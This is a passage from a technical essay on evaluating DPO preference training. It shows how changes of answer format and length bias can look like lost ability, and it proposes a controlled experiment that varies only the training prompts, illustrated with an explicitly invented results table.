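
A pilot with few prompts can be informative. In Karouzos and colleagues' pseudo-labelling experiment, a tenth of the news prompts gave almost the same score as the full set. A pilot on a smaller model is riskier because the best learning rate changes with model size, as Mahadik and colleagues found.

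The target test has to be large enough to detect a loss. With 500 prompts and a win rate near 50%, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the scores before and after training came from separate sets of prompts, a fall of less than about six points could easily be due to chance. Using the same prompts both times usually reduces the error, as does having the judge compare the two models' answers directly.

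### When a change of format looks like lost ability

Training software usually reports how accurately the implicit reward ranks the recorded answers. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that high accuracy doesn't show that the model's own answers have improved. To find out whether they have, the team has to generate new answers from the starting model and the trained model and score them the same way.

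An average over many tests can hide a loss. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct model, DPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 42.2 to 69.7 and a mathematics score from 74.4 to 86.6, but lowered the safety score from 92.1 to 88.9. A test can also show a false loss when the model still gives the right answer but in a form that the marking software can't read.

Aggarwal (2026) came close to making this mistake in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*. Aggarwal used SFT and then DPO to train a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to decline questions that nobody can answer in advance, such as whether a share price will rise. The model was supposed to give its decision on a line beginning "DECISION:". A strict parser that accepted only that label failed to read 13.2% of the model's answers after DPO, compared with 2.8% before. A parser that also accepted "RESPONSE:"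 and a few equivalents failed on 0.5% after DPO and 0.2% before.

DPO had mostly changed the label. The model distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions at least as well as before in nearly every test, so judging it by the strict parser would have meant discarding a successful run.

Aggarwal calls the more lenient parser "semantic", but it only recognises alternative labels and doesn't interpret ordinary prose. Some of the failures were real. On 48 answerable questions about the future, the model gave a readable answer 95.8% of the time before DPO and 79.2% after. The missing answers were unreadable rather than refusals.

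The test prompt's format also affects accuracy. When a prompt left no room for reasoning, the trained models' accuracy on answerable questions fell from 88.9–98.6% to 46.3–77.8%. A team that changes its prompt format between the evaluations before and after training could mistake such a drop for damage from DPO.

Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a larger case in *CantoneseLLM v2*, where they adapted two Qwen3 models to Cantonese. SFT had badly damaged both models' reasoning, and DPO repaired part of the damage. The smaller model's average on a Hong Kong benchmark rose from 48.99 to 59.18, and the larger one's from 61.90 to 64.17.

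The benchmark required models to reply with only the letter of the correct option. The share of answers that did so fell from 99% before SFT to 70% after SFT and 10% after DPO. On a test of Hong Kong law, the larger model's score fell from 89.29 to 77.38, and 29 of its 84 answers did not begin with a letter.

That fall amounts to ten questions, so the change of format is more than large enough to explain it. However, the marking software did not mark all 29 answers wrong. It gave the model credit for 65 answers, and only 55 began with a letter, so it must have accepted at least ten that did not. Only marking the answers again by hand would show how much legal knowledge the model had lost, if any.

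Disobeying an explicit instruction is still a fault, and Cheng and colleagues could have predicted it before training. They had required the chosen answer in every pair to be longer than the rejected one, so length alone always identified the chosen answer. The prompts came from the SFT data and the models had written all the answers themselves, so neither unfamiliar prompts nor off-policy answers can be the cause. The models had learned to prefer longer answers and gave them even when a test question needed a single letter.

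Mechanical changes can also inflate a gain. The larger model's MMLU score rose by 15.93 points, largely because the share of its answers that ran to the length limit fell from 33.7% to 7.9%. Users would benefit from this fix, but it isn't evidence that the model knows more.

These problems are easy to find if the team saves every answer. For both models, the team can count the answers that the parser can't read, that hit the length limit or that break the requested format. It can then mark the answers again with a more lenient parser and read a sample of those that changed from right to wrong. For open-ended prompts, people who know the target field should check the judge, since a general judge may reward a style that doesn't suit the field.

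### A test that changes only the prompts

Even a real loss on target prompts could have a cause other than the source prompts. To test whether the source prompts caused the loss, a team would train one copy of the starting model on preference pairs from source prompts and another copy on pairs from target prompts. Both sets would have the same number of pairs, with answers written by the same model and labelled by the same judge.

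Existing experiments come close, but Karouzos and colleagues compared teacher-made data on only one model and one task. Melikidze and colleagues used four prompt collections that differed in size and were all general.

Answers from the same source can still differ in quality. If the target prompts are harder, the model's best answers to them will be worse, and the two answers in each pair may be closer in quality. Better answers raised win rates considerably in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, so a difference in quality could hide an effect of the prompts or be mistaken for one. The team should grade a sample of answers from both sets and, if their quality differs, repeat the comparison on subsets with similar grades. It should also compare the judge's labels with labels from people who know each field.

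The two runs need the same tuning budget, but their settings can differ because the best learning rate and $\beta$ vary with the data. A fair procedure is to try the same small grid of settings for both runs and choose the best setting for each by its score on target prompts excluded from the final test.

A single training run can mislead, so a comparison needs several random seeds. Aggarwal repeated one SFT recipe six times. On questions about cryptocurrency prices, the resulting models declined unanswerable questions more often than answerable ones, but the gap ranged from 62 to 100 percentage points. DPO runs may vary much less. If their scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and each set has five seeds, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.95 points, so a difference of less than about two points could be chance.

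The team would then score the starting model and both trained models on source and target prompts. The table uses invented numbers to show some possible results, given as changes from the starting model's score.

| Source-trained model, source prompts | Source-trained model, target prompts | Target-trained model, target prompts | What it would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| +8 | +3 | +8 | The source prompts help less than target prompts would, but cause no degradation. |
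| +8 | −5 | +6 | The source prompts are responsible for the degradation. |
| +8 | −5 | −5 | Changing the prompts doesn't help. The answers, the labels or the marking of the target test are more likely causes. |
| −5 | −5 | +6 | The source pairs do harm even in their own domain, so a domain gap can't be the main cause. |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Training had little effect, and the settings need attention first. |

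The starting score cancels out when the team compares the two trained models on target prompts. The team still needs it to distinguish the first two rows, because without it both would show only that target prompts work better.

If the result in the second row appeared in Llama but not in Qwen, the harm would come from the combination of prompts and model. Repeating the comparison in at least three model families would show whether this is common. Three families, two sets of prompts and five seeds would require 30 final runs, plus those used for tuning. A team that can't do that many could start with one family and three seeds, and add others only if results differ more between the two sets of prompts than between seeds.
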